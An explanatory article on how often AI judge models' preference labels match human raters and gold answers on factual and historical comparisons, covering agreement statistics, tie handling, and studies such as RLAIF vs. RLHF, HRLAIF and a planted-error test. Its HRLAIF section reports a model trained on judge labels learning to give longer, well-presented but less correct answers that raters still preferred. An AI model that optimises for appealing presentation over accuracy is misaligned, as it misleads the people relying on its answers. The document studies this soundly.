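# How reliable are AI-generated preference labels on factual and historical comparisons?

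## What is a preference label, and how is its accuracy measured?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect many of these labels to train their models and to compare them. At first the raters were people, such as crowdworkers, contractors, students and occasionally experts. Today the rater is often another language model, called a judge model. Judge models are cheap and fast, so the practical question is how far to trust their labels. For answers about facts, including historical ones, this means measuring both how often the model's label matches a person's and how often the model and the person are each right.

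In a pairwise comparison, a rater chooses between two answers. Suppose somebody asks when and how Constantinople fell to the Ottomans. One answer is a single sentence stating that the city fell on 29 May 1453, after a siege. The other is a good paragraph that describes the young sultan Mehmed II, his enormous cannon and the breach in the land walls, but it gives the year as 1451. Mehmed came to the throne that year, so the error is easy to make and easy to miss. A rater who does not remember the date will probably choose the paragraph. A rater who checks will probably choose the single sentence, though some would still choose the paragraph because they think one wrong digit matters less than everything else it explains. Whatever the rater's reasoning, the preference label records only the choice of A or B.

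### From labels to training

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used preference labels to train a model to write short summaries of Reddit posts. They showed pairs of summaries to paid labelers, who picked the better one, and gathered nearly 65,000 comparisons. They then trained a reward model, a second network that reads a post and a summary and outputs a single number, to give the summaries that labelers picked higher scores than the ones they rejected. Finally, they had the summarizer write summaries, scored them with the reward model, and adjusted the summarizer to produce higher-scoring ones, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

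This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model supplies the comparisons, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) observe in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* that developers frequently use model labels alongside human labels or in place of them.

The step from comparisons to scores rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

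probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true, so if raters keep choosing fluent paragraphs with wrong dates, those paragraphs get high scores and the next model learns to write them. A habit that many raters share can do much more harm than a single bad label, which has little effect.

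### Liking, truth and expert judgement

A preference label can record what a person likes, what is true, or what an expert would conclude. A rater who chooses a paragraph about Mehmed's cannon because they enjoy it is not mistaken about anything. The date Constantinople fell, however, has a right answer that a source can settle. Researchers call the label they treat as correct the gold label, either because they planted the error themselves, because a source decides the matter, or because experts did. Whether the fall of Constantinople drove Europeans to look for sea routes to Asia is a matter of judgement. Historians can weigh the same trade records and the Portuguese voyages that came before 1453 and reach different conclusions. A gold label is still possible for that question, but it rests on agreement among experts, so it is less certain than a gold label for a date.

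Training data seldom separates questions that have a right answer from those that don't. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from feedback, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, and adds that a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into one number. Yet his slides include a factual comparison between the reply "Paris." and a longer one which adds that the city has been the capital since 987. The annotator in the example prefers the longer reply, but the label doesn't show whether anyone checked the date. Stiennon and colleagues told their labelers to rank accuracy third, after essence and clarity, and defined it as fidelity to the Reddit post, so a summary that repeated a poster's wrong date would have counted as accurate.

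Two judge models can match human preferences almost equally well but differ widely in how often they pick the correct answer. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judge models on several collections of paired answers, including MT-Bench, whose labels record which answer human raters preferred, and JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, matched 84% of the preferences on MT-Bench and 66% of the labels on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model from Anthropic, matched 85% and 96%. JudgeBench covers mathematics, coding, creative writing and analysis, so these figures don't directly measure accuracy on history, but they are a good reason not to treat a preference score as a measure of factual accuracy.

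### Why agreement is not accuracy

Agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Accuracy is the share on which a rater's label matches the gold label. The two measures can differ even in very simple conditions.

Suppose people are right with probability p and a model with probability q, and suppose their errors are independent, meaning that an item which trips the people is no likelier than any other to trip the model. In a choice between two answers, they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong:

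agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used this formula to compare human and machine vision, and it also applies to preference labels. If people are right 75% of the time and the model 85%, the expected agreement is 0.6375 (both right) + 0.0375 (both wrong), or 67.5%. A reader who treated that figure as the model's accuracy would wrongly conclude that the model is less accurate than the people. A model that copied every human label, including the wrong ones, would reach 100% agreement but only 75% accuracy.

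An infallible model would agree with people who are right 75% of the time on exactly 75% of items, because it would disagree with them on every item they got wrong. Agreement above 75% therefore means that a model makes some of the same mistakes as these people, whether or not their errors are independent. If the errors are not independent, a model that is right 85% of the time could agree with them on anywhere from 60% of items, if they never get the same item wrong, to 90%, if the people also get wrong every item the model does.

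High agreement on easy material is just as hard to interpret, because it mostly reflects how accurate each rater is. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, points out that two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items even if their errors are independent.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. Some items are hard for everybody, and people and models can share tastes, such as a fondness for longer answers, that lead them to the same mistakes. Researchers who have gold labels can measure this with what Geirhos and colleagues call error consistency. They mark each response as right or wrong, subtract the overlap that the formula predicts from the observed overlap, and divide by the largest value that difference could have. If the people and the model in the example agreed on 80% of items, their error consistency would be (80 − 67.5)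 / (100 − 67.5), or about 0.38, which is well above the 0 expected from independent errors but far from the 1 that complete agreement would give.

When no gold label exists, agreement can still be evidence of accuracy, but only under an assumption about the model's errors. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that agreement with human labels is a lower bound on a model's accuracy, provided that the model does reasonably well on the items people get wrong. For a choice between two answers, the model must be right on more than half of those items. The model in the example meets this condition, so its 67.5% agreement means its accuracy is at least 67.5%. The copying model fails it completely. The condition seems least likely to hold for popular historical errors, since a model may have learned the same wrong story from the same books and websites as its human raters.

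### Correcting for luck

Two raters who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs. If both lean heavily toward one label they will agree much more often than that, again without looking at anything. Statisticians have several ways of removing this luck, and most share one form:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The statistics differ mainly in how they estimate the agreement expected by chance.

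Cohen's kappa, the best known, is for two raters. If one rater says "accurate" for a share s of the items and the other for a share t, chance agreement is st + (1 − s)(1 − t). The independent-error formula has the same form, but its p and q are how often each rater is right, not how often each says "accurate". Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. It averages the share of rater pairs who agree on each item, and needs the same number of ratings for every item. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement. It can handle missing labels and graded scales, where small disagreements should count less than large ones.

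Sources differ slightly on how these statistics relate. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when there are two raters and simple categories. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, say that alpha instead approaches Scott's pi, an older statistic that pools the two raters' label rates. The second account is more exact, but kappa and pi differ visibly only when one rater uses a label noticeably more often than the other.

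Gwet's AC1 keeps the general form and changes the chance term to 2m(1 − m), where m is the average share of items to which the two raters give one of the labels. The effect is large when one label dominates. Take 100 historical claims and two raters, each of whom marks 90 as accurate, and who agree on 86:

| | Rater 2: accurate | Rater 2: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: accurate | 83 | 7 |
| Rater 1: inaccurate | 7 | 3 |

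For kappa, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which gives 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. For AC1 it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which gives 0.68 / 0.82, or about 0.83. A widely used scale by Landis and Koch would call 0.22 "fair" and 0.83 "almost perfect". (Landis and Koch themselves conceded that their cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* records, and Geijer and colleagues consider the scale inappropriate for AC1 in any case.)

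Both calculations are correct. They differ because the raters agree that most of the claims are accurate but mostly disagree about which ones are not. Each rater flagged ten claims as inaccurate, and only three of those were the same (bottom row of the table). If the purpose is to catch errors, the low kappa is the more useful figure.

Kappa does look perverse in some cases. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) studied clinicians diagnosing personality disorders. One pair agreed on nine of ten patients for a particular disorder, but their kappa was zero because one of them had diagnosed nobody with it. Their AC1 was 0.89. Wongpakaran and colleagues take such cases as grounds for preferring AC1. But a kappa of zero is somewhat more reasonable than it looks, because ten patients with one disputed diagnosis give no evidence that the pair could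 identify the same patient as having the disorder. It is better to report AC1 and count the misses separately. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) does this for models that screen papers for literature reviews. It uses AC1 because one label dominates, and it also reports how many relevant papers each model wrongly excluded.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies in which judge models matched experts on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. Such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how common each label is. One study in the same review reports 80% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. Kappa also depends heavily on how common each label is, so Geijer and colleagues advise against comparing values across studies except in broad terms.

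Norman and colleagues report that a judge model with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance correction, but the treatment of ties is a more likely cause. The 85% leaves out every item that people called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them. With three possible labels (A, B and tie) and a chance level near one third, chance correction alone would turn 85% agreement into a kappa of about 0.78.

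### What to do with ties

Many comparisons have no clear winner, and researchers count these ties differently, so the same labels can get different agreement scores. Suppose people call 20 of 100 comparisons ties, and a judge model that never calls a tie matches the human choice on 68 of the other 80. Its agreement is 85% if researchers drop the ties, 68% if they count them as misses, 78% if they give half credit for each, and 88% if they accept any verdict on a tie.

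Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students compare pairs of chatbot answers. Two students judged each pair, and they could choose "no preference". They made the same choice on 59% of pairs, or 81% when "no preference" from either student counted as a match. Kappa was 0.40.

Dropping ties is the most common way to handle them, and it makes labels look most accurate because ties are concentrated among difficult comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. Ties were most frequent between closely matched models, with a median rate of 21% among the closest pairings. The paper describes estimates that leave out ties as best-case. Dropping ties also hides a weakness of judge models. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn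 queries. It matched people better on clear winners than a rival method that scored answers by the key facts in them, but it also chose the opposite winner more often, 1,102 times against 817.

Some rating scales don't allow ties. Lambert describes an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, so every rater had to favor one answer. A label from such a scale can look decisive even when the rater was close to guessing. The forced choice is especially a problem for factual questions when both answers contain an error or neither does.

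### People as the yardstick

When there is no gold label, researchers usually use the rate at which people agree with one another in place of a perfect score. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) calls it standard practice to count a judge model as reliable if it agrees with people about as well as they agree among themselves. This is reasonable, because if two careful people reach the same verdict on 70% of pairs, it makes little sense to fail a model for matching either of them on 70%. Formal tests of whether a model may replace a human rater build on the same comparison.

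The human judgments used to measure a label's accuracy can themselves disagree often. In a 2020 summarization study, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers, kept a chat room open for questions and dismissed the weakest performers. Labelers still agreed with the researchers on only about 73% of comparisons in the training data, and with each other on 72%. Even the researchers, who had designed the task, agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest. These figures exclude pairs on which someone was indifferent, and choosing at random would have given 50%. Where enough shared labels existed, taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so part of the disagreement was noise that more labels could average out. Discussion had a much larger effect, with the researchers agreeing about 95% of the time after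 talking a comparison over, but they may have merely settled on a summary rather than found the better one.

Stiennon and colleagues called their measure "labeler accuracy", but by the definitions above it is agreement, because it compares labels with the researchers' own preferences rather than with a gold label. That is defensible for summaries, since the researchers had decided what a good summary was. It would be much less defensible for a factual question, such as the date of a siege.

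Sometimes human raters agree too little to provide a reference for measuring accuracy. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, human raters agreed with one another at a kappa of just 0.17. The paper concludes that nobody can validate a judge against "a reference that does not exist". Two leading models in the same study agreed with each other at 0.60, but this does not make them a reliable reference, because a shared bias could produce that level of agreement as easily as shared insight could.

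James relays a warning against treating human agreement as a ceiling on how often a model can agree with people, and the independent-error formula shows why. Two people who are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, agree on only 62.5% of items. A model that is right 85% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, would agree with each of them on 67.5%. A model that exceeds the human figure may be more accurate than people, or it may have learned their most common mistakes.

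Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) met the same difficulty in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, where they had 13 models and three doctoral students sort texts from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other, and the two rates rose and fell together from task to task. They point out that when a model and a person differ, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and instructions may allow both readings. Clearer instructions raised agreement among the students and between students and models, which suggests that at least some disagreements arose because both readings were allowed. A factual error, such as dating the fall of Constantinople to 1451, remains an error however the instructions are worded.

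## How often do AI labels match human preferences?

In most published measurements, a judge model picks the same answer as a human rater in about 65% to 85% of comparisons with a clear winner. People agree with one another at similar rates. Agreement varies with the task, the raters, and how researchers turn a model's output into a label.

### How a model produces a label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure for generating AI labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a study from Google. Their prompt opens with instructions, which can be one sentence asking which answer is better or a full page of criteria. A few worked examples may come next, followed by the text and the two candidate answers. The prompt ends with an unfinished line such as "Preferred Response=". A language model assigns a probability to every next word, so the researchers take the probabilities of "1" and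 "2" and rescale them to add to 1. If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.42 and "2" a probability of 0.18, the label is 70% for the first answer and 30% for the second.

Researchers can also ask the judge model to write out its reasoning. Lee and colleagues first had the model explain which answer was better, then added its explanation to the prompt and asked for the verdict.

Judge models tend to favor an answer because of its position, so researchers usually run each comparison twice, with the order swapped. Suppose a judge compares the two answers about the fall of Constantinople and gives the fluent paragraph with the wrong year 70% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. Lee and colleagues would average the two and get 55%, a narrow win for the paragraph. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, instead ask for a written verdict of A, B or tie. The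 same judge would choose each answer once, which they count as a tie, so only averaging produces a label favoring the wrong answer.

A judge model's high confidence in a label is also weak evidence that the label is reliable. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of search results, judge models often reversed their choice when the order of the options changed. In about 75% of those reversals, the model was more than 95% confident both times.

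Researchers can train a reward model on the percentages, so that a 55% label affects it less than a 99% label. Agreement rates omit this difference because researchers compute them by rounding every label to a full vote for one answer, which makes the two labels count equally.

Much of the appeal of AI labels is their low cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label cost $0.67. The AI figure included written reasoning and a repeat with the responses in swapped order. In 2026, Han and Kim spent about $157 on more than 50,000 verdicts, or roughly $0.003 each.

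### The early results

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was the first attempt to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning from AI feedback. People supplied the helpfulness labels, and a model following a list of written principles supplied the harmlessness labels. The resulting chatbot did better than one trained only on example answers. But, as Lee and colleagues point out, Anthropic didn't compare human and AI labels directly, so the experiment couldn't show whether AI labels could replace human ones.

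The 2023 MT-Bench study had GPT-4 and human raters judge the same chatbot answers. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), strong judge models agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat. *MindTailor* (2026) reports that the people agreed with one another on about 81% of comparisons when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included. GPT-4 therefore seemed to agree with human raters about as often as they agreed with one another, and many researchers have since cited the study as a reason to use judge models.

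Lee and colleagues then tested whether AI labels could replace human ones in training. Their judge was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, and their human labels came from existing collections, including the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues. They measured agreement on 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons for each of three tasks. They also trained one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels, and checked how often each gave the higher score to the answer that people preferred, using comparisons that neither had seen:

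| Task | AI labels matching human labels (best prompt) | Reward model trained on human labels | Reward model trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 78.0% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 72.1% | 69.7% |

Lee and colleagues compared the judge's 78.0% agreement with human preferences on summarization to the 73% to 77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues had found among people, and concluded that the judge did well. The comparison favors the model because, for this task alone, Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the human labeler had expressed high confidence, while the human figures include many close calls.

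The choice of judge model affected agreement with human preferences more than the prompt did. Replacing PaLM 2 Large with the smallest model in its family lowered agreement on summaries from 78.0% to 62.7%. Asking for reasoning raised agreement from 76.1% to 77.5% with the short instructions, and adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions lowered it from 77.4% to 69.8%.

### Why the trained models came out equal

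In all three tasks, the reward model trained on AI labels was worse at predicting human choices than the one trained on human labels, but the models trained with it were no worse. Human raters preferred the AI-label summarizer to the starting model 71% of the time and the human-label summarizer 73% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When raters compared the two summarizers directly, each won half the time. In helpful dialogue, raters preferred the AI-label model to the starting model 63% of the time and the human-label model 64% of the time. In harmless dialogue, they judged 88% of the AI-label model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label model.

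This is partly because the test favored the human-label reward model. The held-out comparisons came from the same collection of human labels as its training data, so the model could learn those labelers' particular habits as well as what makes a good summary. Other judges also benefit from training on human preferences. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, a small judge trained this way matched people better than the majority vote of eight judges without that training.

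A more important reason is that random errors mostly cancel out. Suppose people prefer summary A to summary B 80% of the time, and a judge's labels follow the same pattern except that one in ten flips at random. A then wins

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of the labels. In the Bradley–Terry model, A's lead over B shrinks from 1.39 points to 1.05, but A still leads. As long as fewer than half of the labels flip, and they flip at random, the better summary keeps the higher score. The judge will disagree with people on many individual pairs while still pushing the summarizer in the direction they would have chosen.

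Lee and colleagues trained one summarizer on labels from the smallest PaLM 2 model, which agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. Raters still preferred its summaries to those of the starting model 68% of the time. The figure was 71% when the largest model supplied the labels, but the difference was not significant.

A reward model's accuracy also turned out to be a poor guide to the quality of the model it trains. One reward model learned from AI labels made with a short prompt, and another from labels made with detailed instructions and reasoning. The short-prompt reward model predicted human choices better (77.9% against 74.2%), but raters preferred summaries from the model trained with the other one 59% of the time. This is a single comparison, and the preference falls to 55% after adjusting for length, but it is some evidence against reading much into an accuracy gap of a few points.

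A 50% win rate shows that raters liked the human-label and AI-label summarizers equally, but it is weak evidence of how many false statements each made. The two may also have different faults. When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they noticed that the human-label summarizer sometimes made up plausible details, such as a poster's age, where the AI-label one did not. The AI-label summarizer more often wrote clumsy, run-on sentences. A blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but a sample that small could easily miss a modest difference.

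### When the errors favor wrong answers

Random labeling errors cancel out, but a consistent preference for detailed, well-presented wrong answers does not. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a Tencent study, found that this preference can make a model both more popular and less correct.

Their judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they used to compare answers in Chinese and English. Human evaluators then checked 500 pairs from each main category, leaving out ties. Li and colleagues compared these basic labels with labels from a staged procedure:

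| Type of question | Basic AI labels that were right | Staged AI labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.13% | 82.21% |
| Mathematics | 55.55% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.05% | 78.05% |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension, summaries | 56.60% | 56.60% |
| All | 58.60% | 68.35% |

On multiple-choice questions, the basic labels were no better than chance. Li and colleagues attribute this to the judge giving higher scores to answers with more detail and an appealing style, even when they were wrong. The much higher figure for open questions, 78.05%, was measured against evaluators' opinions instead of an answer key, and those opinions are closer to preferences than to gold labels.

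Li and colleagues trained a model on the basic labels and had about 20 annotators assess its answers to 240 Chinese prompts. The annotators preferred its answers to the starting model's 58% of the time. However, the number of answers they considered satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful, fell from 151 to 140. Most of the wins came from better presentation of answers that were already satisfactory, and the extra detail introduced new errors.

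One of their examples gives the model half of a famous couplet from the *Book of Songs*, a collection of ancient Chinese poetry, and asks for the next line. The starting model supplied only that line. After training on AI labels, the model quoted a long passage and added a partly inaccurate commentary on the poem, and its answer no longer counted as satisfactory.

A drop of 11 answers in 240 could be partly due to chance. The benchmark results are stronger evidence. The model's average score on four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding fell from 47.26 to 39.42 after 360 training steps.

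The staged procedure applies to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The judge first compares each final answer with a standard answer. It ranks every correct response above every wrong one and treats wrong responses as tied. It then compares the reasoning only among the correct responses. This procedure raised the overall share of correct labels by 9.75 points, with all of the gain coming from those two categories. A model trained on the staged labels and some extra examples of harmful prompts gave 156 satisfactory answers out of 240, and annotators preferred it to the starting model 57% of the time. Its benchmark average was 47.31 after 360 steps, almost the same as before training, but it too declined with longer training.

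The judge had the correct answer, so the gain doesn't show that asking questions in stages would help a judge that has to rely on its own knowledge, as it must for most historical questions people ask a chatbot.

### Agreement does not predict the result of training

If random errors cancel and consistent ones don't, the agreement rate alone should only weakly predict the results of training. An experiment outside language models supports this. In the Apple study *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of movements, and the majority decided the human label. The competing synthetic labels came from a hand-written formula for good movement, so they weren't AI labels in the sense used here.

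In the first round, the human and synthetic labels covered the same movements and matched on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. Yet the two runners trained on these labels performed almost equally well, reaching 101% and 96% of the score of a figure trained directly on the formula. The gap was largest for walking, where the labels had matched most often. The walker trained on human labels reached 87%, and the one trained on synthetic labels reached 69%.

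After ten rounds of labels, the figures trained with synthetic labels pulled ahead in all three tasks, most clearly in standing (96% against 61%). Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggled to guide the figure once both movements in a pair looked nearly right.

Three tasks are too few to establish a general rule, and the synthetic labels had an advantage because the same formula was used to produce them and to grade the results. The study shows that labels can differ on four in ten pairs and still lead to similar behavior. It can't show that this much disagreement is safe for factual answers, because a simulated walker makes no factual claims that could be wrong.

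### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) report agreement of up to 90.33% between a human annotator and a model, one of the highest recent figures. They generated prompts from a Chinese catalog of university subjects, covering the humanities, social sciences and sciences, and sampled 300 of them with two answers each. Three doctoral students in computer science and six models from 2024 or earlier chose the better answer or called a tie.

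That figure comes from one student and one model, DeepSeek V2.5. The same model agreed with the other two students on 79.67% and 82.33% of pairs. Across all 18 student-model combinations, agreement ranged from 74.25% to 90.33% and averaged about 83%. The students agreed with one another on about 78% of pairs.

The models agreed with each other even more often, on roughly 90% to 96% of pairs. They may have recognized the better answer more reliably than the students did, or they may have shared a taste in answers. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, especially since computer scientists were judging answers from the whole university curriculum and would often have had no special knowledge of the subject.

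OpenAI's GDPval (2025), which tests models on professional work, used specialists instead. Experts in each field compare the finished products without knowing which came from a model. OpenAI also built an automated grader to predict the experts' choices and released it with an open set of 220 tasks. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a page of notes on the results, reports that the grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Both figures were highest for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. The grader is based on GPT-5, and it matched the experts' choices less closely when it assessed capable OpenAI models. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying they "do not consider it a full substitute for industry expert graders."

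*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in a film that exists in several versions. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers against a reference answer. In a pilot check, university members made 96 comparisons of answers and called 39 of them equal. On the other 57, their choice matched GPT-4o-mini's ranking 41 times, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 59% to 82%. Counting the ties as misses would lower the observed rate to 43%.

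Some studies compare a judge with a majority of people rather than with individuals. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 online participants each chose the better argument in 10 pairs, drawn from a pool of 50, and the judge model matched the majority on 72.0% of pairs. An accurate judge agrees more often with a majority than with one person, because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes. If errors are independent, a model that is right 85% of the time agrees with a person who is right 75% of the time on 67.5% of items. It agrees with the majority of three such people on about 74%. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that its judges agreed with the human majority more than pairs of people agreed with each other, and rightly warns that this comparison isn't symmetric.

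The most recent large measurement is also one of the least favorable. In a study published in November 2026, Han and Kim took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with a vote from one visitor between April and July 2025. They left out comparisons that the visitor had called a tie. Five judge models then read every pair in both orders:

| Judge model | Developer | Kappa with visitors' votes |
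|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 0.302 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.266 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.202 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.052 |

These values are hard to compare with the percentages from other studies, partly because a judge's tie always counts as a miss. They can be converted approximately if votes and verdicts split evenly between the left and right answers. Opus 5.5 tied on 11.6% of comparisons, so by chance it would match half of the remaining 88.4%, or 44.2% of the total. Its kappa of 0.202 then implies that it matched about 55.5% of all votes, and about 63% when it picked a winner. The same calculation gives about 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 54% for GPT-6 Luna, which Han and Kim ran with reasoning turned off.

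This is well below the 80% or more on MT-Bench, but judge models haven't necessarily become worse. Each Arena label is one anonymous visitor's choice, and the nine competing systems were mostly strong, so many answers were probably close in quality. Han and Kim also cite a September 2026 analysis of 1,460 comparisons by Arena, the company behind the site. Even when all 12 judge models chose the same answer, the visitor agreed only 60.6% of the time. Either the visitors' votes are very noisy or the judges share preferences that visitors do not, and one vote per comparison isn't enough to tell which.

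Han and Kim pooled the votes on 23 pairs of systems for which visitors had a statistically clear favorite. Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite each picked the same favorite as the visitors in 22 of them, despite disagreeing with a large share of the individual votes. Much of their disagreement must therefore have canceled out when the votes were pooled. Luna had a clear favorite in only 14 of the pairs and matched the visitors in 7, so its disagreements did not cancel out, and collecting more of its verdicts would not have fixed this.

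### What an overall rate says about factual comparisons

A rate such as 80% averages over all kinds of comparisons, and often only a few of them depend on a fact. Suppose a collection has 1,000 comparisons, and 100 of them set a correct date or name against a wrong one. Two judges each match people on 82% of the other 900. If one judge matches them on 55 of the factual comparisons and the other on 95, their overall rates are 79.3% and 83.3%. These rates are close, although the first judge does barely better than chance on questions of fact. In a real example, the basic labels in Li and colleagues had an overall rate of 58.60%, which combined 48% on one type of question with 78% on another.

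Even a separate rate for factual comparisons would be hard to interpret, because a judge that notices errors people miss will agree with people less often than one that misses the same errors. In Han and Kim's results, the larger Anthropic models matched visitors less often than the small one did. They suggest a similar explanation, that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but they did not test it.

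Asking about particular qualities can make human labels more consistent. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), pairs of people agreed on the overall winner in 246 of 396 comparisons (62%), but they agreed on which answer was better in a specific respect in 1,003 of 1,087 (92%). Most of the cases had produced disagreement, so the 62% is probably lower than it would be for ordinary answers. Still, the gap suggests that people often see the same strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently. An overall label records only the result of that weighing, so the judgment about accuracy is lost. Arena (2026) now has a leaderboard that ranks models by the factual accuracy of their responses as well as by human preference, which would be of little use if the votes already measured both.

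Remeli and Hardt are more optimistic, arguing in *Correct Looks Better* that pairwise comparisons reveal how models rank for accuracy. This can be true even if individual labels are unreliable, because a ranking pools many comparisons and the random errors cancel. It is less useful to someone who needs to know whether the label on one pair of answers about 1453 is right, or whose raters and judge all believe the same popular mistake. Researchers in those situations need comparisons with a known correct answer, and the simplest way to get them is to plant the errors themselves.

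## Who is more accurate when one answer contains known errors?

When one of two answers contains planted errors, ordinary people and judge models pick the more accurate answer at similar rates. A model that can search the web may do slightly better than people, but the most direct evidence is one small experiment whose human participants were not experts.

In a planted-error test, researchers take two good answers to the same question and change a few facts in one, so they know which answer should win without relying on anyone's opinion. People and models then judge the same pairs, and researchers measure how often each picks the unaltered answer. Unlike an agreement rate, this accuracy score rises when a model notices an error that people missed.

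### A test with 100 pairs of answers

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They took 100 questions from LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write two answers to each, usually about five sentences long. They then edited one answer in each pair by hand to add one to three errors, such as wrong names, numbers or dates, while trying not to change the style. When they noticed an obvious error in the other answer, they corrected it. They called the resulting dataset LongFact pairwise.

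One of the questions asks what architecture inspired the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Both answers are fluent and give the same architect and starting date. One correctly gives the tower eight stories, while the other gives it nine and lists "possibly sabotage" among the causes of its tilt. A reader has to know the tower or look it up to choose well. Even the better answer wrongly dates the last bell to 1377, although the largest bell dates from the 1650s. The gold label therefore means only that one answer probably has fewer errors than the other.

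Three non-expert annotators judged all 100 pairs and could call a tie. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, judged them with two different prompts, and again with a fact-checking tool attached:

| Rater | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human annotators, ties left out | 76.83% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 63% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% |
| GPT-4o with fact-checker, plain prompt as fallback | 81% |
| GPT-4o with fact-checker, detailed prompt as fallback | 80% |

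The human figure of 77% leaves out ties, which made up 18% of the annotators' judgments, while GPT-4o had to choose every time. If the annotators had flipped a coin for each tie, they would have been right about 72% of the time. Of every 100 judgments, 82 were choices, 63 of which were right, and half of the 18 coin flips would add another 9. This estimate is probably a little low, because people who have to choose between answers that seem equal often do better than chance. A fair figure for the annotators is between 72% and 77%.

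GPT-4o with the fact-checker scores slightly above that range. With only 100 pairs, an observed accuracy of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 87%, so the lead over people could be due to chance. The last two rows of the table are not independent evidence of a lead, because Findeis and colleagues reused the same fact-checking runs for both. The choice of prompt mattered only for the roughly 2% of pairs on which the system fell back on a judge without tools.

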